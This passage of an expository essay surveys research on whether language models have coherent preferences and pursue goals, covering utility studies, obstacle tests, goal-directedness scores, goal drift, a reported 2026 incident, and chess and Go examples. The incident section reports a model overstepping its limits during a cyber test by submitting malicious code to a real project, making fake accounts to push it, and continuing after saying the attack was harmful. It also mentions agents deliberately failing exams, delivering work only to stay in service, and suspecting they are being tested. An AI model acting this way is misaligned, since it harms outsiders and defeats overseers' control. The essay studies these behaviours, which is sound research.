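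Averaging over both orders matters because models often favour an option for its position in the list. When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it chose option A in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model always picks A when it is indifferent but has to choose. The results in this example support that conclusion, because a model that ignored the content would have picked A at every amount.

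The most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) was that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) asked the same model to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a rating scale. The model favoured some countries over others when the scale had no midpoint, but chose "No preference" for every pair when the scale included a midpoint with that label.

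The model may have chosen "No preference" because it learned that this is the respectable answer, not because it values all lives equally. Even so, the ranking on its own is weak evidence that the model would sacrifice people of one nationality for another. As with Sen's apples, adding an option changed how the model treated the others, and the observer has to work out why.

Khan and colleagues also gave five models questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4o's rankings, and those of a smaller version, hardly changed when they translated or rephrased the questions or relabelled the options. The results are compatible, since the two teams asked about different things and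 the translated and rephrased questions still forced a choice. The rankings could still depend on the models having no way to decline, even though rewording hardly changed them.

### Circles, averages and multiple rankings

Wasson and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.2, on conflicts between seven moral principles, such as loyalty and avoiding physical harm. The models had to say which of two wrongs was worse, without reasoning first. Testing each model at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation produced 60 sets of 21 comparisons. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so they didn't need to repeat the questions.

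A single ranking fitted the more likely answers in 36 of the 60 sets, whereas coin tosses would produce a complete ranking of seven items only about once in 416 attempts. The rankings were often weak, though. The model gave at least 90% probability to the higher-ranked side of every comparison in only eight sets, six of which came from GPT-5.2. Swapping the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of them, physical harm went from the worst wrong to the second least bad in Grok's ranking.

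When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over severity and order, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. But for three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the 12 sets of answers that went into it. Averaging can cancel a preference for one position, as Mazeika and colleagues intended, but it can also produce a clear ranking that the model never used.

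In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether noise could explain circular preferences. If each item has one utility and the noise is equally large for all items, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C at least as reliably as it makes either other choice. Seven openly available models broke this rule on four tasks far more often than chance would allow, even when the wording and order stayed the same. For example, when one model had to decide whom a runaway car should hit, it chose to hit an athlete rather than an executive and an executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

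The rule doesn't apply to the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which lets the noise differ between outcomes. With unequal noise, choices based on a single utility function can break the rule, but the usual choices can't go in a circle the way they did with the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. They suggest that a language model may be more like a parliament than a single agent, because it learned from millions of authors with incompatible values. But some models also needed several rankings when they compared the populations of American cities or the half-lives of isotopes. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about three for the cities. A city has only one population, so these rankings can't reflect competing values. They may come from different ways of guessing, and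 some of the rankings on moral questions may too.

Models chose more consistently on a simpler subject, when Buchanan and Foster asked 12 of them to choose between investments described only by expected return and risk. After correcting for position, they found that every model always preferred an investment that was both safer and more profitable, and transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to a perfect 1. But adding a third investment that was clearly worse than the others changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. Sen's explanation doesn't apply here, because an investor learns nothing about the original two from seeing a bad third one. The models' rankings stayed fairly stable, so the added investment would mostly affect close decisions.

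### Whether the preferences guide behaviour

Most of these choices had no consequences, since the models did not receive what they chose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. When the tasks were Quora questions, circular preferences were rarer in more capable models (a correlation of −0.67). On professional tasks, the evidence for this trend largely disappeared once the researchers excluded models that strongly preferred options listed in one position.

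Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include those models, arguing that circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. Mazeika and colleagues would read much of the same behaviour as indifference. The $3,000 example suggests that researchers could decide between these readings by making one option clearly better and checking whether the model still picks by position.

A more direct check is to see whether a model works harder for something it says it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured the preferences of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, over outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. One utility ranking per model and subject predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that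 if its work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked either high or low.

Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the higher-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models could do better, because judges preferred the work done after a plea for extra effort 76.8% of the time. What the prize would fund also made some difference, since judges preferred work done for a harmful cause over work with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. The models' preferences were very orderly but seem not to have worked as goals, at least in this setting.

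Utility functions can still describe real decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models patients' details and asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out, or defer the decision. From each model's decisions and its own estimates of the probability of illness, they inferred how bad it seemed to consider a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. These inferred preferences accounted for 61–82% of the decisions, depending on the model. The preferences that the models stated when asked accounted for only 24–60%.

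The fitted costs changed when Yamin and colleagues added a probability to the prompt, even when it was the model's own earlier estimate. The models deferred less often, as though deferring had a higher cost. With their own estimates in the prompt, the refitted costs accounted for 85–100% of decisions, so each model looked more like a utility maximizer than before, but with a different utility function. The original costs were no use for predicting how much a model would improve when it was given the correct probabilities. The correlation between predicted and actual improvements was −0.26 with the original costs and 0.75 with costs fitted to the new decisions.

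## Testing whether a goal is pursued through obstacles and over time

A utility function that fits an agent's choices may have no influence on what the agent does. A more direct test is to give the agent a task, put obstacles in its way, and see whether the same outcome still occurs.

### The obstacle test

Suppose an office assistant that runs on a language model emails a sales report to a client every Friday. It may be working to get the report to the client, or it may just have a habit of sending an email on Fridays. On an ordinary Friday both explanations predict the same behaviour. A tester can separate them like this:

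1. State the candidate goal so that anyone can check it: the client has this week's report by five o'clock.
2. Measure how often this happens on ordinary Fridays.
3. Block the usual route, for example by switching off email, but leave another one open, such as a folder that the client can see.
4. Run the task many times and record whether the client has the report, however it got there.
5. Change the starting point. For example, a colleague might already have delivered the report.

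The last change is useful because responding to it takes almost no skill. An assistant working towards the outcome has nothing left to do, while one acting out of habit sends the report again.

If the assistant keeps retrying the failed email server instead of using the folder, or says it has sent the report without checking, that is evidence against its having the goal. But this holds only if the assistant could tell that email had failed, was able to use the folder, and had no reason to avoid it.

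The tester can check these conditions separately. Suppose the assistant uses the folder in only 2 of 20 runs when email is down. If it succeeds in 19 of 20 runs when directly asked to put a file there, lack of skill can't be the reason. If a reminder that the folder exists raises its use from 2 runs to 18, the assistant was probably missing information. If the reminder changes nothing, the assistant may give the outcome little weight, or it may be obeying a rule against shared folders. Such a rule limits the means an agent will use but doesn't show that it lacks the goal, which it could still pursue by asking the owner for permission.

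*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) bases a measure on this difference between ability and use. It defines goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards the goal in its instructions. For example, if a task has two independent stages, and a model completes each one 90% of the time when it attempts that stage alone, it should complete the whole task about 81% of the time. If it completes the task only 50% of the time, it succeeds about 62% as often as its abilities predict.

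Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four tasks that required the models to combine several abilities, and used smaller subtasks to estimate each ability. Most of the models, which are all now several generations old, were not fully goal-directed. However, combining abilities may itself be a skill, so a model that loses its place between the first stage of a task and the second may be trying but lack that skill.

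A system that passes the test may still be pursuing a different goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable, because a system with a different objective may behave well when that is useful to it. The office assistant, for example, might deliver reports only because assistants that deliver reports stay in service. To tell these goals apart, the tester would need a situation in which delivering the report and staying in service require different actions.

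### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The obstacle test gives a yes-or-no result for one goal in one situation. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, proposes a formal numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better an observer can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that the agent is pursuing a given goal rather than acting at random.

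The goal first has to yield predictions. For a single decision, the probability of each action is:

P(a) ∝ e^(β × u(a))

Here u(a) is the expected utility of action a under the supposed goal, and β is how strongly the goal governs the choice. This is the rule that Buchanan and Foster applied to language models' choices, with β in place of 1/T. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. The observer uses whichever β fits the behaviour best, so a clumsy agent can still count as goal-directed. With n actions available, the score is then:

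score = average of [log₂ P(chosen action) − log₂(1/n)]

If an agent makes several decisions, their scores are added together. Using logarithms to base 2 gives the score in bits. Each bit means that, on a geometric average, the goal makes the observed behaviour twice as likely as random choice does.

For example, an agent might have four actions, one of which is best and the others equally bad. If it takes the best action 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, the best-fitting β reproduces those percentages exactly. The score is 0.85 × log₂(0.85/0.25) + 3 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.25), or about 1.15 bits. The table gives other four-action cases.

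| What the agent does | Supposed goal | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | The best action's result | 2 |
| Takes the best action 85% of the time, each other 5% | The best action's result | 1.15 |
| Splits evenly between two equally good actions | What those two achieve | 1 |
| Always takes the same one of two equally good actions | What those two achieve | 1 |
| Takes all four actions equally often | Any | 0 |
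| Avoids the right answer, picks evenly among the other three | Answering correctly | 0.42 |

The third and fourth agents get the same score, although one varies its actions and the other never does. The two good actions serve the goal equally well, so knowing the goal doesn't make the steady agent's choices any easier to predict than the changeable agent's.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* illustrates the same point more sharply with the example of a mouse. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or right, and the mouse can see which. If it always goes towards the cheese, it turns left on half of its runs and scores 1 bit, the maximum for two actions. If it goes the right way 80% of the time, it scores 0.28 bits (0.19 in the natural logarithms that the paper uses). A mouse that always turned left would be perfectly consistent but would score 0, because the position of the cheese would not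 affect what it did.

The last row of the table is the agent from an earlier section that fails exams on purpose. Its score is positive because β can be negative, which predicts that the agent will steer away from the supposed goal. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that a result came about by accident. They suggest adding a minus sign to such scores if readers want to distinguish avoidance from pursuit. On one question, 0.42 bits is weak evidence. Over 20 questions it adds up to 8.3 bits, since a pure guesser would miss all 20 only about once in 315 exams. A student with 20 firm misconceptions would also miss them all, so a high score rules out chance but not error.

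The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in a small grid game, where an agent crosses the board beside a cliff and wind sometimes pushes it off course. Making the agent's moves more random lowered the score towards zero, as it should. But even a perfect player's score fell when the researchers enlarged the target area from one square to four, because more ways of playing now reached the target. The score stayed higher when they searched over possible goals instead of fixing one, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and a narrower goal described that behaviour better.

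A low score may therefore mean that the goal is easy to achieve, or that the observer is testing for the wrong goal. If the supposed goal can concern the agent's own actions, any agent whose behaviour never varies gets the maximum score, which is the same problem as with the twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the score measures how much evidence a set of recorded variables provides for a goal, and that a system may have a goal even when those variables provide no evidence of it.

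The score also doesn't always distinguish a final goal from a step towards one. If an agent's actions can affect a later outcome only through an intermediate one, the agent will provably look at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the later one. Suppose the assistant's actions can affect whether it stays in service only through whether the client gets the report. An assistant that cares about staying in service will then look at least as goal-directed towards getting the report to the client as towards staying in service.

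*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues against objective measures of goal-directedness and applies the same argument to attempts to locate goals inside a model. It suggests studying how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations instead. The objection matters less for testing whether a system has a particular goal, chosen in advance, than for measuring how goal-directed the system is with a single number.

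The score has two practical limits. Computing it requires running different strategies in the agent's environment, so nobody can calculate it from a log of past behaviour alone. It also describes behaviour only under the conditions the observer sampled. An obstacle test changes those conditions, which MacDermott and colleagues suggest could separate true goals from ones that merely happen to fit the observed behaviour.

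### Goal drift in long tasks

An agent that gets around every obstacle at first may still drift away from its goal over several hours, which researchers call goal drift. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to pressures towards competing objectives, over sequences of more than 100,000 tokens. All the models drifted to some degree, but the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, drifted very little.

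That result is reassuring about stable pursuit only for tasks no longer or harder than the test. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing its goal at each step and never recovers it, about 90% of runs will still be pursuing the goal after 100 steps, but only 37% after 1,000. Arike and colleagues considered their own environment too simple to measure drift reliably in a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and recommended longer and more complex tasks. They also tested only goals given in a prompt. A goal that a model acquired in training might be harder to dislodge, or the agent might drift towards it and away from the prompted goal.

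To locate drift, a tester can give an agent the same small choice at several points in a long task, for instance by offering a tempting but irrelevant job after 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. An agent that takes the job more often later in the task is drifting. If it takes the job and then returns to its original work, it was distracted but kept the goal.

### One run and many runs

All these tests need several runs, and pooling the results can hide a goal. For example, the system that saves money in one run and gives it away in the next might make 20 decisions per run. Over many runs, it saves and gives equally often, so neither goal predicts its decisions better than chance, and it scores 0. If each run is scored separately, a single goal predicts all 20 decisions, and the score is 20 bits per run.

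The observer had to look at the run before choosing which goal to test, which makes a good fit only slightly easier to find by luck. A model that made every decision by coin toss would make 20 identical choices only about once in 524,000 runs. With one decision per run, the test would be worthless, because any single choice fits one of the two goals perfectly.

In this case, the distinction a *Hot Mess of AI* co-author drew between consistency across runs and consistency of errors within a run matters in practice. If saving is the right thing to do, the system errs in half of its runs, and its error-incoherence is 0.5 by squared error, the same as a guesser's. But in a run that goes wrong, all 20 decisions are wrong in the same direction. A researcher who compared only the tenth decision of every run would see noise, but anyone affected by a bad run would face an agent that kept giving the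 money away.

It matters whether the goal belongs to a single run, the model that produces all the runs, or a group of copies that share files or messages. Changing the prompt, the model or the shared notes can help to decide which. If a new prompt replaces the goal, the goal belonged to the run. If the same goal appears under many unrelated prompts, it more likely belongs to the model. If a different model can continue the plan from the shared notes, but deleting the notes ends it, the plan depended more on the notes than on either model.

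A single long run can raise this problem too. When an agent's record grows too long for the model to read at once, the software has the model summarize it and continue from the summary. The run is then a series of shorter stretches, each dependent on the summary of what came before, even though it looks like the work of one agent with a steady purpose.

### The July 2026 UK AI Security Institute test

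In July 2026, Mythos 5, an Anthropic model restricted to selected cybersecurity partners, faced something close to an unplanned obstacle test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and that the safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models were off for the exercise.

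In the most serious run, the intended methods failed. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the model then wrongly treated an unrelated software project as part of the exercise and submitted malicious code to it. When the maintainer refused the code, the model created fake accounts to argue for it. The maintainer refused again, and the run ended at its time limit. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

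The model seems to have pursued a fixed goal in this run, finding a new approach each time it met a barrier. Infobae reports Anthropic's view that the model had no aims of its own and stayed on the assigned task throughout, which fits the evidence from that run. However, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, in some of the institute's runs the agent went straight to the harmful method rather than using it as a last resort, even though it had instructions for solving the task as intended.

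Mythos 5 behaved inconsistently across runs. By Anthropic's count, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, so two runs picked at random would match on this point about 67% of the time. This inconsistency doesn't by itself show that the model was acting erratically, because it could have been trying to get the same flag in every run, whether or not it broke the rules.

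The institute then examined the most serious run by changing the information the model was given (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The researchers took the summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly called real people simulated. They then made nine versions of the summary, adding between 0 and 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue 25 times from each version, with a simulator in place of the internet. They also asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

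After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. It usually stopped only when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be between about 3% and 31%.

Most of the other models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their behaviour depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

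A model's stated view of an action is therefore a poor guide to whether it will take that action in the middle of a task. Many people would call this contradiction incoherent, yet the attack was as consistent as any behaviour in the experiment. The explicit prohibition worked far better than the facts about the maintainer, which suggests that the model gave weight to instructions about the task and very little to a stranger's interests.

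The model may have believed, while it worked, that the maintainer was simulated, in which case it was mistaken rather than indifferent. Järviniemi and colleagues doubt that the mistake was innocent. They list 15 types of bad argument that models gave when asked if the maintainer was real, such as that the project used AI coding tools, or that a fair exercise would need this route to be solvable. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which permitted the attack, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning and think the most likely motive is to complete the task, although they had no access to the training process that might have produced it.

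In Anthropic's replays, warning the model was more effective before the attack began than after. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, from one point in the original record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. According to Infobae, a warning about harm to real people before the attack began cut the 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model gave it up in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this momentum and attributes it to progress notes in which the model treated its approach as settled.

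This probably explains why the institute's clarifications had so little effect, since its replays began when the model was about to submit the code. An agent that cared only about the flag would have had as much reason to continue before the attack as during it. The model's greater persistence during the attack suggests that it was committed to a plan as well as to getting the flag. Giving it the flag halfway through the attack would help test this, because an agent that wanted only the flag would then have no reason to continue.

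### Models that stopped

The institute placed eight models in 100 simulated exercises to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer. The models' reasons for holding back help distinguish unwillingness from inability. Opus 5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical barriers.

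GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, so its results look as restrained as any model's in the test, but its stated reasons suggest that it might have gone further if doing so had been easier. Opus 4.8 attempted delivery in 8% of runs, but in 153 of its 200 runs, the exercise was unfinished when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. Järviniemi and colleagues think its rate could have been higher in longer tests.

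The low attack rates of the newest Anthropic models also don't settle whether they are less willing to attack, because those models more often raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its attacks may be weaker evidence of what it would do to a target it took to be real.

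## Judging an agent that is more capable than its observer

An obstacle test works when the tester understands the task well enough to tell a blocked route from an open one. If the agent is much better at the task than the tester, the tester may be unable to follow what it is doing, and actions that bring the goal closer may look aimless.

### Uncertain moves and predictable results

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It played far better than its programmers, so they could not have predicted its every move. Anyone who could have done so could have played just as well by making the predicted moves. But the programmers still knew that it would try to win, and they had good reason to expect that it usually would.

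Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalizes this to any domain too complicated for perfect play, where a less intelligent agent cannot predict exactly what a more intelligent one will do. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a story about a character with superhuman intelligence. The resulting state of mind is called Vingean uncertainty, in which observers become less sure of an agent's next move and more sure of the final result as their confidence in its ability grows.

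The principle doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, because an attentive adult already plays it perfectly. A reader of the Arbital article objected that a person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its calculations on paper, but admitted that this would take far too long. Predictability therefore depends on the observer's time and tools, as it did for the engineer who could work out a chatbot's answer from a copy of the model and the seed.

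### A player that copies the observer's forecast

A thought experiment shows the difference between being unpredictable and being aimless. Suppose an observer watches Deep Blue and, before each move, assigns a probability to each move it could make. A second player, RandomBlue, has no skill and picks each move at random, using the probabilities the observer would give Deep Blue in the same position. If the observer thinks Deep Blue is 30% likely to castle, RandomBlue castles 30% of the time.

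| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Observer's forecast of the next move | The observer's probabilities | Exactly the same |
| Observer's forecast of the result | Almost certainly a win | Almost certainly a loss |
| Observer's reaction to a surprising move | It is probably better than it looks | It is probably as bad as it looks |

How badly RandomBlue plays depends on the observer. A beginner might give each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance. That forecast is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of the 20 moves will occur, but a player who followed it would move at random. A better observer produces a better RandomBlue, though still a weak one. Suppose the observer can't see that certain moves lose the game, and gives them a total probability of 5% on every turn. Deep Blue almost never plays such moves, but RandomBlue gets through 40 turns without playing one only about 13% of the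 time (0.95⁴⁰).

An observer with unlimited computing power would contradict itself if it had the same expectations about the two players' moves but different expectations about their results, because the moves determine the result. It could follow every possible game to its end and add up the probabilities of the games that Deep Blue wins. If its forecasts for the two players matched in every position, their chances of winning against the same opponent would have to match too. But such an observer would also see which moves win, and would expect Deep Blue to play them.

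A simpler case shows why an ordinary observer can hold both beliefs. A safe has two ten-digit numbers printed on its door, and its code is four digits from the middle of their product. One person has a calculator and another picks digits at random. An observer who can't do the multiplication gives each possible digit a one-in-ten chance, whoever is at the dial. Yet the observer knows that the person with the calculator will open the safe, and that the other has one chance in 10,000. As with the best move in chess, the observer can see everything needed to work out the code but can't do the calculation.

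This is also why the observer should interpret a surprising move differently depending on who played it. If Deep Blue plays a move that the observer thought very unlikely, it must have rated that move above the observer's favourite, so the observer should suspect that the move has merits they missed. RandomBlue would have picked the same move by chance, so the observer still has good reason to think it poor.

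Now suppose the observer doesn't know which of the two is playing and considers them equally likely. Watching the moves does not help, because each move is as likely from one player as from the other. The result helps a great deal. If Deep Blue wins 99% of its games and RandomBlue 1%, then after one win:

odds = (1 / 1) × (0.99 / 0.01) = 99 to 1 in favour of Deep Blue

The starting odds also matter. An observer who began at 1,000 to 1 in favour of RandomBlue would still favour it by about 10 to 1 after one win, and would favour Deep Blue by about the same margin after a second. Results are much less informative when skill has little effect on the outcome. If the two players won 60% and 40% of their games, an observer starting at even odds would need to see 12 wins in a row to pass 99 to 1.

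### Chess endgames that grandmasters cannot follow

The perfect endgame player from an earlier section is a real example. Programmers build its table by working backwards. They start with every position in which Black is checkmated, then find the positions from which White can give mate at once, then those in which Black can't prevent this, and so on until they find no more positions from which White can force mate. Using the table, White always plays the quickest win and Black the longest defence.

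In 2000 Ken Thompson and Peter Karrer used this method to find a 262-move win for White with a rook and a knight against two knights. The Dutch writer and chess player Tim Krabbé played through it and concluded that a grandmaster would understand it no better than a beginner.

Players cannot see that White is making progress. When a team in Moscow found a mate in 549 moves, Krabbé compared the positions after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 moves and found that all five looked equally far from a win. Black's pieces seemed, if anything, freer after 400 moves than after 200. An observer who checked the board every hundred moves would have concluded that White was playing aimlessly. The evidence that White was playing towards mate is that White mates whatever Black does, and that evidence does not appear in any shorter stretch of the game.

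An earlier record shows that a perfect move can look like a mistake to someone who assumes a slightly different goal. In 1991 Lewis Stiller computed a long win in the same type of endgame, but his program searched for the quickest way to reach a simpler won endgame rather than the quickest mate. White captures a knight on move 243 and mates on move 246, although a different move 243 would have forced mate by move 245. The capture wastes a move if the goal is the quickest mate, but it is perfect for the program's goal.

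### Move 37 and AlphaGo's real mistakes

In chess endgames, a complete table shows which moves are best, but nobody has such a table for Go, a board game in which players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game has become the standard example of a machine's move that experts failed to understand.

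The move was a common type of attack, but further from the edge of the board than players normally make it. *What was so great about Move 37*, a LessWrong discussion, describes the live broadcast. The commentator Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else, apparently assuming that the person entering the moves had clicked on the wrong point. His co-commentator said he had thought it was a mistake. According to Quartz's *It's not a human move*, some people watching thought the program must have a glitch. Google Arts & Culture quotes one commentator who double-checked his screens and then called it "an original move". Lee took almost 15 minutes to reply. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports that after losing, he said he had never felt ahead in the game.

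Analysts have since studied the move with stronger programs. In the LessWrong discussion, the main developer of one such program, KataGo, judged that it was a good move but not the only one, that it hardly changed either side's chances, and that Lee's reply was fine. KataGo's neural network gives the move a probability of about 25% before searching ahead, so it is a fairly natural choice for a modern program. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have exchanged one pair of moves elsewhere and then played it. The popular story that move 37 won the game is therefore exaggerated, but the move was sound, and some of the best-informed observers in the world mistook it for a typing error.

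Observers also misjudged AlphaGo because they were wrong about its goal. Irpan (2016) discusses an endgame move that gave up some free points, which many commentators called a mistake. AlphaGo was trying to maximize its chance of winning, and a win by one point counted the same as a win by twenty. Such a program would cut a ten-point lead to one point if that raised its chance of winning from 95% to 99%. The commentators were applying a rule that makes sense for human players, who Irpan suspects pursue large leads because they know their own estimates are rough and want room for errors.

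This kind of explanation may not fit every odd move. After the first game, Anders Kierulf discussed in *Four More Games* a move that a professional had called slack, and wondered whether AlphaGo had already calculated that it was winning and was removing the last risks. He rightly wanted to see the program's own evaluation of the move, because without it he could only guess.

ZME Science (2016) reports that commentators on the fourth game saw several moves they would normally have called mistakes, but held back because AlphaGo had played strange moves before and won. This time the moves were mistakes. DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, said that AlphaGo went wrong on move 79 and that its evaluation did not reflect the error until move 87. Lee's move 78, which Redmond called "really brilliant" in American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4*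 (2016), had set up a fight that the program misread. Slides from the University of Alberta (2016) describe a position with many threats, none of which worked without the others, and suggest that AlphaGo may have had too many combinations to search. Lee won the game, though AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

According to KataGo's developer, modern Go programs are far better than people at judging calm positions, where many moves are reasonable and differ only slightly. They are weakest in sharp fights that require exact calculation, and professionals still occasionally outcalculate them there. Knowing this would have helped the commentators, because move 37 was a judgement in a calm position, while the trouble at move 79 came in a sharp fight. An agent's record justifies trusting a strange action only to the extent that the record comes from similar situations.

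Even a win doesn't settle whether a particular move was good. Early in the fifth game, AlphaGo made a move that looked like a mistake. *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), Google's account of the match, says it could have been a creative new move. AlphaGo won that game, but a strong player can win after a mistake.

### The 2023 survey of intelligence and coherence

If people tend to see disorder in actions they cannot follow, their ratings of how coherent something is may depend on how well they understand it. This is the main difficulty with the survey Sohl-Dickstein ran to test his hot mess theory.

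Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances who had a PhD or were working towards one and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked these entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One of the intelligence raters had also drawn up the list of organisms. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the raters his hypothesis, and he gave each rater the entities in a different random order. Nobody rated both qualities, so no rater could make the two rankings fit a theory about how intelligence and coherence are related.

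He asked the intelligence raters to judge an entity's capability and, as far as possible, ignore how effectively the entity uses it. He asked the coherence raters the three-part question from an earlier section, about a single utility function, self-consistent goals and self-undermining behaviour. He told them to judge machine-learning models by how they behave on tasks after training, not by what they do during training.

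Sohl-Dickstein averaged each group's rankings. Among living creatures, among organizations and among machine-learning models, the entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be those the other group ranked as less coherent. At the same level of rated intelligence, machine-learning models were ranked far less coherent than living creatures. Comparisons between categories are shaky, though. One rater placed every organization above every individual human because organizations are made of humans, and a commenter who looked at the data found that only two of the five intelligence raters had placed GPT-3 above an oak tree.

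The intelligence raters largely agreed, but the coherence raters often produced very different rankings. Sohl-Dickstein noted that the overall trend was still larger than its error bars. He also warned that so much disagreement should make people suspicious of what the question had measured, since raters may have interpreted it differently. Averaging helps somewhat with random error, but not if one rater was thinking about utility functions and another about self-sabotage. The averaged ranking might then describe neither idea of coherence, just as some language models' averaged moral rankings matched none of the answers that went into them.

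For organizations, a commenter offered a further explanation that has nothing to do with the raters. People list organizations they have heard of, and an organization may become well known by being either clever or well coordinated. Those that are neither rarely make the list, so the listed organizations that lack one quality will tend to have the other, even if the two are unrelated in organizations generally. The commenter did not think this explained the results for animals and plants.

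### What the raters may have judged

Several commenters proposed that the raters had judged how simple an entity is to describe. One imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. An oak that needs water will not pull the lever, which the obstacle test counts as evidence against the oak pursuing water as a goal the way an animal might. But the oak seems coherent because a short description covers most of what it does, whereas a rat takes much longer to describe.

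Another commenter made a similar point about the thermostat, which Sohl-Dickstein had charted as having high coherence and low intelligence. A device that responds to a stimulus in a fixed way appears to pursue a goal only in the conditions it was built for. In other conditions, the same response may not serve the supposed goal. A rater who pictures a thermostat on a living-room wall will miss this.

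The commenter also argued that more intelligent entities tend to be more general. They have more goals and more ways to reach each one, so an observer who predicts them by reasoning from ends to means will be wrong more often. Such an entity may look less coherent than a simple one even if it is more goal-directed. A related proposal was that intelligent things operate in more varied environments. Someone replied that amoebas and thermostats are found in at least as many places as people are, so the variety must be in the behaviour.

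Sohl-Dickstein anticipated this criticism when he suggested that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but harder to understand. On this reading, the survey measured how well observers could predict each entity, and Vingean uncertainty would lead us to expect the low scores that clever entities received.

The reading is plausible but unproven, and the ratings may be at least partly accurate. One commenter suggested that an agent with many options finds it harder to pick the best, so its typical performance falls further behind what it could do. For example, a person who runs the heating with the window open seems disorganized, while a thermostat in the same room does not, because only the person could easily have shut the window. The person is in fact wasting energy, and the observer understands what is going on.

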